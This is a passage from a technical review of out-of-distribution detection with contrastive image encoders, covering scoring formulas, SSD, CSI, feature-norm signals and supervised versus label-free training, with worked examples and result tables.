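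Even the encoder's last layer may not give the best features. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Bolya and others that intermediate layers give the best features in contrastive image encoders. In the paper's own tests on 15 encoders, choosing the best layer and component instead of the usual final output helped more on datasets where the usual features did badly, such as sketches and microscope images. None of the 15 was a standard contrastive encoder such as CLIP, so the paper does not test whether the same holds for those. Still, a poor result from the last layer is weak evidence about the whole network.

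### Images generated from a feature vector

A probe tests only for properties that researchers have chosen in advance. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) introduces a method that doesn't require choosing them. It uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern, and trains it to be guided by a feature vector. Given one vector and many starting patterns, the model generates many different images. Properties that stay the same across all the images should be encoded in the vector, and properties that vary should not be.

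Suppose the vector comes from a photograph of a puppy on a lawn. If every generated image shows a puppy on grass but the puppy faces in different directions, the features contain information about the grass but not the direction. The spread of the images corresponds to the term $H(x|z)$ in the mutual information between the image $x$ and its features $z$.

The method works only if the generated images have the features that guided them. To check this, Bordes and colleagues fed the images back into the encoder and compared the resulting features with those of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For DINO, the closest match was almost always the original photograph.

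Images generated from the encoder's output preserved the background, the object's size and whether the photograph was in colour or grey, and largely preserved the background's range of colours. Training had randomly altered size and colour, so the encoder had not become invariant to these augmentations. Images generated from the projection head's features varied widely in background and other details, and had little more than the general subject in common. These results agree with the probes on SimCLR and extend the finding to label-free encoders trained without explicit non-matches, such as Barlow Twins. Networks trained with labels also preserved size and overall colours, but much less detail of the background and the object's appearance.

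These comparisons rely on looking at sample images, so they don't measure how much information each encoder retains. The generator also adds information from its training data, ImageNet, where bananas are nearly always yellow. If every image it generates from a vector shows a yellow banana, the vector may contain the colour, or only enough information to identify a banana.

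## How does a detector turn features into a score?

The same features can succeed with one scoring formula and fail with another. In *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the rotation of photographs of faces without glasses, then tested whether it could detect faces with glasses. Using the network's confidence about the rotation as the score, as earlier detectors did, gave an AUROC of 0.514, about the same as guessing. A density score on the same network's features gave 0.774. The features contained information about glasses, but the rotation score didn't reflect it, probably because glasses don't make it harder to tell which way up a face is.

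### Four scoring formulas

Let $z$ be the features of the input and $z_1$ to $z_n$ those of the training images. In each formula below, a higher score means a more unusual input.

Kernel density estimation places a small bump of width $h$ on every training image and adds up the bumps at the position of the input. Low density gives a high score:

$$s(z) = -\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\Big)$$

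Nearest-neighbour distance uses only the $k$-th closest training image, $z_{(k)}$:

$$s(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, rescale all vectors to length one before measuring this distance. They use the 50th nearest neighbour for CIFAR-10 and the 200th for CIFAR-100, which makes the score less sensitive to a few odd training images than using the single nearest neighbour would.

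Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input lies from the mean, relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. With one Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) fitted to all the data, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, it is

$$s(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

If class labels are available, the detector can fit one Gaussian per class and take the distance to the closest:

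$$s(z) = \min_c \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (z-\mu_c)}$$

Many papers leave out the square root, which does not change the ranking of inputs.

### An example with two axes

Suppose the features have two axes. On the class axis, the two training classes have means of +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The other axis holds non-label information such as background brightness, and both classes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 on it. One unusual input belongs to a new class and lies at the origin, halfway between the training classes. Another is a different kind of image at (1, 15), which matches the first class's mean on the class axis but is extreme on the non-label axis.

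With one Gaussian per class, the new-class input is 1/0.2 = 5 standard deviations from either mean, and the other input is 15/3 = 5 standard deviations from the mean of the first class. For an in-distribution input, each of the two axes adds 1 to the squared distance on average, so a typical distance is √2, or about 1.4. The table compares this score with two others, using the root mean square for in-distribution inputs.

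| Score | New class, (0, 0) | Different kind, (1, 15) | Typical ID input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one Gaussian per class | 5 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Mahalanobis, one overall Gaussian | 0 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Straight-line distance to the nearest class mean | 1 | 15 | 3.0 |

The overall Gaussian is centred between the two classes, exactly where the new class lies, so it gives the new-class input the most ordinary score possible. Straight-line distance also fails, because ordinary inputs vary so much on the non-label axis that about 74% of them are farther from their class mean than the new-class input is.

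Nearest-neighbour distance detects both inputs without labels if there are enough training images. With 5,000 training images per class, the input at the origin is typically about 0.4 from its nearest neighbour, and the input at (1, 15) is about 4 from its own. An ordinary input usually has a neighbour within about 0.02.

Now suppose training has removed the non-label axis. The input at (1, 15) then lies exactly on a class mean and has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while the new-class input is still at a distance of 5. No formula can recover the lost difference from these features, though a second encoder that retained it could filter out such inputs.

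Keeping non-label information can also make new classes harder to detect, because a score that adds up all directions includes their ordinary variation. Suppose the non-label axes are independent and normally distributed, and a new class differs from the known ones only on the class axis, where it always lies at zero. With two features in total, the per-class Mahalanobis score separates the new class almost perfectly. With 64 features, its AUROC is about 0.93, and with 2,048, the size of a ResNet-50's output, only about 0.60. The new class is just as far away on the class axis, but the additional axes add more random variation to the score.

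In trained networks, the best score also depends on the out-of-distribution data. Sun and colleagues applied two scores to the same network, trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. The table shows FPR95, where lower is better. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 are collections of scene images.

| Score | House numbers | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 9.2% | 67.7% | 6.0% | 23.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
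| Nearest neighbour | 28.0% | 18.5% | 24.7% | 26.7% | 47.8% | 29.1% |

The nearest-neighbour score was better on average but worse on three of the five datasets. Non-Gaussian features may explain the large failures of the Mahalanobis score. In a statistical test, Sun and colleagues found that the features within each class were not normally distributed. How the network was trained can also change whether kernel density or Mahalanobis distance works better.

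### SSD: one Gaussian on contrastive features

*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) uses no labels at any stage. It trains an encoder on the in-distribution images with SimCLR's loss, discards the projection head and rescales the encoder's output to length one. It then computes the mean and covariance of the training features and scores each new input by its Mahalanobis distance from that mean. The method can also divide the training features into clusters and fit a Gaussian to each. More clusters improved detection with features from earlier layers, but a single Gaussian worked best with features from the last layers, which gave the best detection overall.

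A single Gaussian missed the new class in the example above, which has only two axes. Real features have many more, and a new class may differ on one where the known classes hardly vary. Suppose the example has a third axis on which both known classes have a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.1, and the new class lies at 0.5. Its distance under the overall Gaussian is then 5, compared with about 1.7 for a typical in-distribution input. Straight-line distance still misses it, because 0.5 is small compared with the variation on the non-label axis.

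Sehwag and colleagues measured how well each direction in their encoder's feature space separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 on its own. The directions in which CIFAR-10 varied most separated the two datasets worst. Straight-line distance gives those directions the most weight, and Mahalanobis distance removes that extra weight by dividing by the variance along each direction.

The table compares SSD's AUROC with that of two other label-free detectors. An autoencoder compresses an image and reconstructs it, and a large reconstruction error marks the image as unusual. The rotation method trains a network to predict how an image has been rotated.

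| Training images | OOD images | Autoencoder | Rotation | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.025 | 0.979 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.513 | 0.812 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.030 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.514 | 0.501 | 0.696 |

The autoencoder did far worse than random guessing on house numbers because it almost always gave them lower scores than CIFAR photographs. SSD detected house numbers easily but had difficulty detecting CIFAR-10 images after training on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

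Part of that difficulty lies in the score. In a variant of SSD, the detector also receives a few examples of the out-of-distribution data. It fits a second Gaussian to them and subtracts the squared distance to it:

$$s(z) = (z-\mu_{in})^\top \Sigma_{in}^{-1}(z-\mu_{in}) - (z-\mu_{ood})^\top \Sigma_{ood}^{-1}(z-\mu_{ood})$$

With five images from each CIFAR-10 class, the AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.783. The encoder was the same, so the features already contained information that distance from the training data alone did not capture. Fifty images are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, so Sehwag and colleagues used an estimator that pulls the matrix towards a simpler one. The AUROC was already 0.771 before they added altered copies of the 50 images, so the estimator accounted for most of the gain. This variant requires knowing what kind of unusual input to expect,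 which is often impossible.

The encoder's training also affects detection. With a smaller network, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 0.667 at a temperature of 0.001, 0.855 at 0.1 and 0.895 at 0.5. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 classes also rose, from 70.8% to 90.5%. With STL-10, a set of larger photographs of ten kinds of object, adding 10,000 unlabelled images to the original 5,000 raised the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.947 to 0.994.

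### Even spreading and density

Contrastive training has a drawback for detectors based on distance or density. Sohn and colleagues point out that if the training images spread evenly over the sphere of length-one vectors, every unusual input has a training image close by.

The formulas show the conflict directly. For vectors of length one, the squared distance $\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2$ equals $2 - 2\,z \cdot z_i$. The logarithm of the kernel density is therefore, apart from a constant,

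$$\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\Big(\frac{z \cdot z_i}{h^2}\Big)$$

This has the same form as the spreading term of the contrastive loss, with $h^2$ as the temperature. Contrastive training lowers this quantity at the training images, but a density detector needs it to be high there and low elsewhere. The conflict is less severe in practice because the loss acts on the head's output, while Sohn and colleagues compute the density from the encoder's output.

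They also changed the training by adding rotated copies of every image and treating each copy as a separate image. The loss then spreads upright and rotated images over the sphere together, which can leave the upright ones in a smaller region. This raised the average AUROC of kernel density from 0.890 to 0.924 for detectors trained on a single CIFAR-10 class and tested on the other nine.

### CSI: rotated copies as non-matches

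Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) independently developed the same idea in *CSI* (contrasting shifted instances) and designed a score for it. They rotate each training image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees to make four copies, then take two of SimCLR's usual views of each copy. Two views of the same copy count as a match, but views of different copies of the same image do not.

Orientation now helps the network identify the matching image, so the head's output can retain orientation, unlike when SimCLR uses rotation as an ordinary augmentation. CSI also trains a linear classifier to predict the rotation and adds the classifier's loss to the contrastive loss. The rotated copies serve as artificial out-of-distribution images, so the encoder has to learn how ordinary images differ from altered ones.

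The basic score combines two quantities, both computed from the head's output $z(x)$:

$$s(x) = -\max_m \cos\big(z(x), z(x_m)\big)\,\lVert z(x)\rVert$$

The first is the similarity to the closest training image $x_m$, and the second is the length of the feature vector. The minus sign makes unusual inputs score higher, as in the other formulas. To save time, the detector can replace the training images with cluster centres, one for every 100 images, which lowered the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 by only 0.001.

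CSI computes its full score by rotating the test image to all four positions and comparing each version with training images rotated by the same angle. It then adds the rotation classifier's outputs for the correct rotations and averages the total over many random views of the input.

When trained on a single CIFAR-10 class, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier method. The averages were 0.896 and 0.798 on 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, and 0.916 and 0.857 on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes. Some pairs of classes remained difficult, and the results depended on which class of the pair was used for training. A detector trained on cats had an AUROC of only 0.670 against dogs, while one trained on dogs reached 0.903 against cats.

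### Which transformations help

Tack and colleagues tested six transformations in two ways, first counting the transformed images as matches, as in ordinary augmentation, and then counting them as non-matches. Plain SimCLR had an AUROC of 0.879 on the single-class CIFAR-10 test. The second column shows how well plain SimCLR separated transformed images from the originals.

| Transformation | Separation from originals | AUROC as matches | AUROC as non-matches |
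|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a patch | 0.795 | 0.843 | 0.885 |
| Reducing to edges | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.883 |
| Adding noise | 0.744 | 0.855 | 0.893 |
| Blurring | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.892 |
| Shuffling pieces | 0.838 | 0.731 | 0.907 |
| Rotating | 0.852 | 0.765 | 0.943 |

Treating the transformed images as non-matches always improved detection, while treating them as matches usually hurt it. Tack and colleagues recommend choosing the transformation that SimCLR separates most easily from the originals. This rule correctly picks rotation, but it is only a rough guide, because hiding a patch ranks third and improved the AUROC by just 0.006.

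SimCLR's usual augmentations were still necessary. Removing random cropping lowered the AUROC from 0.879 to 0.557, removing colour distortion lowered it to 0.788, and removing random greyscale conversion lowered it to 0.784. However, using greyscale copies as non-matches gave 0.883. Whether a detector benefits from colour information therefore depends partly on how training treats greyscale images.

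The gain from rotation comes from both the features and the score. The basic score with a single view of each input reached 0.913 on the fully trained network, already higher than plain SimCLR, and the full score reached 0.943. A linear probe would not have shown the improvement in the features. In networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, probe accuracy on the ten classes was 90.2% for CSI and 90.5% for SimCLR.

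Rotation tends to help only if rotated images are unusual. SimCLR trained on photographs of textures separated rotated textures from the originals with an AUROC of 0.506, no better than guessing. When the detector was tested on fabrics, using rotated copies as non-matches lowered its AUROC from 0.703 to 0.659, while using noisy copies raised it to 0.801. *Understanding Normalization in Contrastive Representation Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Le-Gia and Ahn, 2023) reports a much larger loss on microscope images of white blood cells, where SimCLR reached 0.859 and CSI only 0.623. On aerial photographs, CSI did better than SimCLR (0.785 against 0.728), even though these images also have no natural upright position.

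The benefit is also less clear when the training data contain several classes. In *Cluster-aware Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Out-of-distribution Detection*, Chen, Gui and Fan (2023) trained CSI and SimCLR on all of CIFAR-10 without labels and used a CSI-type score for both. CSI was slightly better at detecting CIFAR-100 images (0.914 compared with 0.905), but SimCLR was better at detecting blends of two CIFAR-10 images (0.859 compared with 0.825).

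Detectors can score well on some test sets by picking up flaws in how the images were processed. In an appendix to *CSI*, Tack and colleagues show that two widely used sets of resized photographs, taken from LSUN and ImageNet, contain noise from a faulty resizing procedure. A measure of pixel smoothness that uses no neural network separated them from CIFAR-10 with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.905, but scored only 0.441 and 0.528 on correctly resized versions. On the corrected LSUN images, Chen, Gui and Fan found that SimCLR scored higher than CSI (0.973 versus 0.928).

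### Why feature length carries a signal

The length of a feature vector can help detect out-of-distribution images, even though the contrastive loss compares only the vectors' directions. In the single-class CIFAR-10 test reported in *CSI*, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.901 for similarity to the nearest training image and 0.933 for the two together. SSD and the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues cannot use length because they rescale every vector to length one.

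Le-Gia and Ahn explain the signal by how features vary between views. Suppose the features of one image's views scatter around a mean vector of length $\mu$. They proved that the expected cosine between two views increases with $\mu$ if the scatter stays the same, because the same sideways movement changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. If the scatter is entirely sideways, has total variance $\sigma^2$ and spreads over many directions, the expected cosine is approximately

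$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

For $\sigma = 1$, the agreement between matching views is 0.5 at a length of 1, 0.9 at a length of 3 and 0.99 at a length of 10. The network can therefore make matching views agree by lengthening their vectors, but training encourages this only for images like those in the training data. Consistent with this, measurements on trained networks found nearly the same scatter for in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, but a much larger $\mu$ relative to the scatter for in-distribution ones.

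*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, based on individual training steps. Changing a vector's length does not change its cosine with another vector, so the gradient is perpendicular to the vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, a perpendicular step makes the vector longer. For example, a step of 0.5 takes a vector of length 2 to √(4 + 0.25), or about 2.06. Images of common types receive more of these steps, so their features should grow more. In a simulation with classes of unequal size, the most frequent classes ended up with the longest vectors.

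A real network applies the same weights to every image, and most training procedures penalise large weights. Vectors can therefore become shorter during training even though each gradient on its own would lengthen them. Le-Gia and Ahn observed that vector lengths rose for a few epochs and then gradually fell for all images, but remained greater for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution ones.

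Draganov and colleagues also checked that the difference was not just due to the choice of datasets. Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave the longest vectors, on average, to their training images, slightly shorter ones to new CIFAR-10 images and much shorter ones to CIFAR-100 images. Models trained on CIFAR-100 gave shorter vectors to CIFAR-10 images. This held for both SimCLR and SimSiam, so the effect does not require explicit non-matches.

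However, images of a familiar kind can also have short vectors. Within the training datasets, images with shorter vectors were harder to classify from their neighbours, and human labellers agreed less about them. A detector based on length may therefore flag a blurry or ambiguous photograph of a familiar object. Draganov and colleagues leave open how closely length is related to an input's dissimilarity from the training data.

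Length is also a weak signal when the encoder is poor for the task. On single classes of ImageNet-30, Le-Gia and Ahn found that SimCLR's feature length had an AUROC of 0.648, and combining it with similarity raised this to only 0.667. They therefore trained the network to give known outliers feature vectors of length zero. With a large collection of other ImageNet photographs as outliers, the AUROC rose to 0.977. With rotated copies in place of real outliers and CSI as the contrastive method, it was 0.873, below the 0.916 of ordinary CSI. *BootOOD* (2025) also generates its own outliers, but it moves length-based detection into a separate head so that it interferes less with classification.

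## How do class labels change the features, and with them the detection results?

SSD and CSI learn their features without class labels. Training with labels separates the known classes more clearly, so an image that belongs to none of them is more likely to stand out. But it can also lead the network to discard other information, which a detector may need to recognise an unusual image that resembles a known class.

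### What labelled training rewards

Cross-entropy depends on the features only through the class scores. With ten equally common classes, a label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and once the features determine the label, no further information about the image can lower the loss. But the loss does not penalise extra information, so the features can keep background brightness in directions that do not affect the class scores, just as SimCLR's encoder can keep rotation in directions that do not affect the projection head's output.

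Supervised contrastive learning is stricter because it compares the vectors of different images directly. Two puppies count as a match, so any difference between their vectors lowers their similarity and raises the loss. *The Details Matter* (Fu et al., 2022) builds on a 2021 proof by Florian Graf and others about the lowest possible loss. A sufficiently flexible network reaches this minimum by giving all images of a class the same vector and placing the K class vectors as far apart as possible, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two. For two classes the vectors point in opposite directions, and for ten the cosine is about −0.11. Class collapse is the state in which all images of a class receive almost the same feature vector. As in SimCLR, the loss usually acts on the projection head's output, so the encoder's output may retain more.

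In the earlier example with a class axis and a non-label axis, collapse would remove the non-label axis, making the different kind of image impossible to detect. But it would also shrink the spread on the class axis, making the new class easier to detect.

A detector receives only new images, and a proof about the training images may not hold for them. Xue and colleagues studied this in their linear model, where an image has a class (dog or cat) and a subclass (fluffy or not). Every solution with the lowest supervised contrastive loss collapses each class on the training images. With some of these solutions, a linear classifier can still predict the subclass of new images almost perfectly, but with the solution that has the smallest weights, it does no better than chance.

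In a simulation with gradient descent, the four combinations of class and subclass were well separated at epoch 45. As training continued, the two subclasses within each class merged, so the network unlearned the subclass distinction. If deep networks behave the same way, the length of training affects how much non-label information survives.

### A loss that keeps subgroups apart

Fu and colleagues use the word strata for subgroups that the labels do not record, such as sleeping, jumping and swatting cats. Their loss adds a term that pushes images of the same class apart:

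$$L_{\text{spread}} = \alpha L_{\text{attract}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{repel}}$$

For one view, let $P$ be the images in the batch with the same label, $N$ the images with other labels, and $s_+$ the similarity to the other view of the same image. The two terms are

$$L_{\text{attract}} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{\exp(s_p/\tau)}{\exp(s_p/\tau) + \sum_{n \in N}\exp(s_n/\tau)}$$

$$L_{\text{repel}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_+/\tau)}{\sum_{p \in P}\exp(s_p/\tau)}$$

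The attracting term trains the network to place the second puppy closer than the truck. The repelling term trains it to pick out the puppy's second view among images of dogs. All the candidates are dogs, so the class doesn't distinguish them, and the network has to use the pose, the fur or the lawn. Zhang and colleagues' staged training uses the same principle, with clusters in place of labels.

To test what the features retained, Fu and colleagues trained networks on broad classes, such as animals and vehicles for CIFAR-10. They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier to recognise the original, finer classes. With their loss, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.6 points higher than with the ordinary supervised contrastive loss. The gain was only 0.2 points on MNIST, where the broad classes were digits below five and the rest. The maximum gain in the abstract is 4.4 points, presumably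 over the better of two baselines, since the paper also compares their loss with SimCLR's.

Fu and colleagues did not test out-of-distribution detection in their main experiments. Their closest test was a search for wrong labels, in which they flagged training images that lay far from the rest of their class. With 20% of the labels wrong, correcting the flagged ones recovered 75% of performance, compared with 45% for ordinary supervised contrastive features. Images from common subgroups clustered tightly, but images from rare ones were scattered through the feature space, so a distance score might mistakenly flag a cat in a rare pose as out-of-distribution.

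### How close is label-free training to supervised training?

Label-free training pushes apart the two puppies, which supervised contrastive training would pull together. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025) show in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the label-free loss is nevertheless close to that of a supervised variant, called the "negatives-only" loss. This variant uses labels only to remove images of the same class from the non-matches, so it neither pulls the second puppy closer nor pushes it away.

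Write $L_{\text{free}}$ for the label-free loss and $L_{\text{neg}}$ for the negatives-only loss, both in a common variant that leaves the match out of the denominator. For $C$ classes of equal size, and cosine similarities without a temperature,

$$L_{\text{neg}} \le L_{\text{free}} \le L_{\text{neg}} + \log\Big(1 + \frac{e^2}{C-1}\Big)$$

The two losses differ only in that the label-free denominator also includes terms for images of the same class. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so every term lies between $1/e$ and $e$, and an extra term can be at most $e^2$ times as large as any other. With $C$ classes, images of other classes also outnumber those of the same class by $C - 1$ to one. The gap between the losses is therefore at most 0.60 for ten classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. In experiments, the gap stayed below this limit and shrank as the number of classes grew.

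The bound is less informative at the temperatures that many networks use. With a temperature $\tau$, the $e^2$ in the bound becomes $e^{2/\tau}$. For 100 classes, the bound is 0.44 at a temperature of 0.5, but at 0.1 it is 15.4, which is too large to be useful. The bound also holds for every division of the images into classes of equal size, including a random one, so it cannot explain on its own why label-free features tend to group images by their real classes.

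Label-free features separate the classes along a few directions and keep most of their other variation, which may include background, pose and colour. Luthra, Yang and Galanti prove that the lowest negatives-only loss requires class collapse, even though that loss never directly pulls images of the same class together. Label-free training cannot cause this collapse, because its loss does not depend on which images form a class. In trained networks, label-free training lowered the within-class variance along the line between two class averages by about a factor of ten, relative to the distance between them, but total within-class variance fell only modestly. Negatives-only training lowered both substantially.

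The remaining difference is large enough to affect classification. With 100 labelled images per class, linear probes on CIFAR-10 reached 86.3% accuracy after label-free training and 95.6% after negatives-only training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 61.7% after label-free training and 73.7% after negatives-only training. Luthra, Yang and Galanti acknowledge that two losses with similar values can produce different features.

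In a follow-up paper, *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) compared the features themselves. They trained networks from the same starting weights, with the same batches and augmentations, and measured the similarity of their features with centred kernel alignment. This method calculates how similar each pair of images is within each network, then compares the results between networks. A score of 1 means identical structure. After 1,000 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, label-free features scored 0.87 against negatives-only features but only 0.043 against ordinary supervised contrastive features.

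Label-free training thus resembles a supervised method that never pulls different images of a class together. The resemblance grew with the number of classes and with the temperature, but declined when training continued much longer. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti note that their bounds can become vacuous after the first few epochs of large-scale training, so the theory guarantees little here.

### Combining contrastive training with labels

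If labels separate classes and label-free training retains other information, a detector might benefit from both. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues argued this with a toy example in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020). Each input has two coordinates, and the first alone distinguishes the two known classes. Unusual inputs differ from the training data in the second coordinate. A network trained only with labels can discard the second coordinate, and a density score on its features gave an AUROC of 0.67. Adding contrastive training raised it to 1.00.

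For photographs, they used a ResNet-50 three times the usual width, which outputs 6,144 numbers. It has two heads, a SimCLR projection head and a linear classifier. Training begins with 1,000 epochs of the contrastive loss alone. A shorter second stage, of 100 epochs for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, minimises

$$L_{\text{con}} + \lambda L_{\text{class}}$$

with $\lambda = 100$. The detector then fits one Gaussian per class to the encoder's output and scores an input by its log density under the best-fitting one. This is the per-class Mahalanobis score with a correction for how widely each class spreads.

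The classification loss also includes label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. This prevents the network from continually lowering the loss by pushing features further out to raise the correct class score, and it makes the features of each class cluster more tightly. The table shows how much each change contributed to AUROC.

| Training | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
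|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.639 | 0.811 | 0.967 |
| Labels with smoothing | 0.741 | 0.908 | 0.992 |
| Labels and contrastive loss | 0.721 | 0.909 | 0.988 |
| All three | 0.783 | 0.929 | 0.995 |

Contrastive training helped on all three pairs, but label smoothing alone helped about as much. Label smoothing makes classes more compact without rewarding any new information, so the detector had fallen short partly because its feature distribution did not suit its Gaussian score. Combining the two changes worked better than either alone, which suggests that contrastive training also added something else.

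The labels mattered more for telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart than for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100 increased the AUROC from 0.721 to 0.786 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and from 0.883 to 0.929 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but only from 0.993 to 0.995 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The best temperature for detection was about 1, whereas SimCLR's best for classifying ImageNet was 0.1.

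The full method averaged 0.902 over the three pairs, and outlier exposure, which trains on examples of unusual images, averaged 0.891. On the hardest pair, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the full method's FPR95 was still 81.8%, compared with 93.1% for the network trained only with labels.

### Measuring difficulty with the confusion log probability

An average over three pairs hides large differences between the classes inside each dataset. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 should find an orange easier to flag than a leopard, since CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs but no fruit. Winkens and colleagues introduced the confusion log probability to measure this. They trained five classifiers on the known and unusual images together, with all their labels, and recorded how much probability the classifiers gave to the known classes when shown new unusual images:

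$$\text{CLP} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\Big)$$

$D$ is the set of unusual test images, $C_{\text{in}}$ is the set of known classes, and $c_k(x)$ is the average probability the classifiers give to class $k$. A value near zero means that even classifiers trained to tell the two groups apart confuse them, so the images are near OOD. A very negative value means the images are far OOD.

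With CIFAR-10 as the known data, leopards have a value of −1.93, which means the classifiers gave them a 15% probability of belonging to a CIFAR-10 class. Oak trees have a value of −5.34, or a probability of 0.5%. The CIFAR-100 classes range from −7.4 to −0.8, which covers both near and far OOD, while all the house numbers are below −7.5. Contrastive training helped most with near images, raising AUROC by 0.18 for those with values between −5 and 0.

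The measure requires labelled examples of the unusual images, so it can describe a benchmark but can't predict what a deployed detector will encounter. It is also asymmetric, because CIFAR-100 images may look more like CIFAR-10 classes than CIFAR-10 images look like CIFAR-100 classes.

The remaining errors were mostly vehicles. CIFAR-10 contains cars and trucks, and the detector accepted many pickup trucks and buses from CIFAR-100 as ordinary. Contrastive training made some of these errors worse. The network trained only with labels ranked one pickup truck as more unusual than 49% of CIFAR-10 test images, but the network with contrastive training ranked it as more unusual than only 8%.

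### Three kinds of training, two scores

Winkens and colleagues always used labels at some stage of training, whereas Keshtmand and colleagues compared features trained with and without them. They trained ResNet-50 networks for 300 epochs with cross-entropy, MoCo or supervised contrastive loss, using the same augmentations, and averaged the results over eight repeats. They expected MoCo to do well on images very different from the training data, because a network needs a lot of information about each photograph to distinguish it from all the others.

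The detectors score the features with either per-class Mahalanobis distance, which uses class labels, or kernel density, which does not. The MoCo detector with the Mahalanobis score therefore uses labels, although MoCo training does not. The table shows AUROC for cross-entropy, MoCo and supervised contrastive training, in that order.

| Training images | OOD images | Per-class Mahalanobis | Kernel density |
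|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.891 / 0.908 / 0.950 | 0.950 / 0.574 / 0.962 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.875 / 0.784 / 0.902 | 0.883 / 0.576 / 0.882 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.858 / 0.828 / 0.818 | 0.853 / 0.567 / 0.828 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.731 / 0.614 / 0.746 | 0.726 / 0.569 / 0.736 |

After training on CIFAR-10, and with the Mahalanobis score, MoCo detected house numbers slightly better than cross-entropy did, but CIFAR-100 much worse. Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that label-free features can compete with supervised ones on far OOD data but are ineffective on near OOD data.

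With kernel density, MoCo was close to chance on all four pairs. This is less surprising given that the MoCo loss spreads features evenly, which conflicts with density scoring. Keshtmand and colleagues applied the loss directly to the encoder's 128-dimensional output and scored that same output, so there was no projection head to reduce the conflict.

### How the features spread

Keshtmand and colleagues looked for an explanation in the shape of the feature distribution. Their first measure, spectral decay, indicates how many directions the features vary in. It takes the singular values of the training features, which give the amount of variation along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and divides them by their sum. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between a uniform distribution and these shares:

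$$\rho = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{D}\log\frac{1/D}{p_i}$$

$\rho$ is 0 when four directions have equal shares, and 0.43 when their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A low value means that many directions matter.

MoCo had the lowest spectral decay on all five training sets. Supervised contrastive features had lower values than cross-entropy features on every set except CIFAR-100, and on those four sets they also gave better detection with the Mahalanobis score. Keshtmand and colleagues take this as a sign that many directions of variation help detection. But MoCo had the most such directions and was the best of the three on only three of the 16 pairs they tested, so detection evidently also depends on the kind of variation or on which directions the score uses.

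The second measure concerns how distinctive each class is. Keshtmand and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to all the training features and one to each class, and computed the KL divergence from the overall distribution to each class:

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_c^{-1}\Sigma) + (\mu_c-\mu)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(\mu_c-\mu) - d + \log\frac{\det \Sigma_c}{\det \Sigma}\Big]$$

where $d$ is the number of features. In the earlier example, the classes have averages of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on the class axis, which gives a divergence of 23.4. With a standard deviation of 2, the classes would overlap almost completely and the divergence would be only 0.14. The non-label axis adds nothing in either case, because the features are distributed the same way along it in each class as in the whole dataset.

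| Training images | MoCo | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 173.8 | 567.5 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 249.1 | 1,484.2 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 122.2 | 468.8 |
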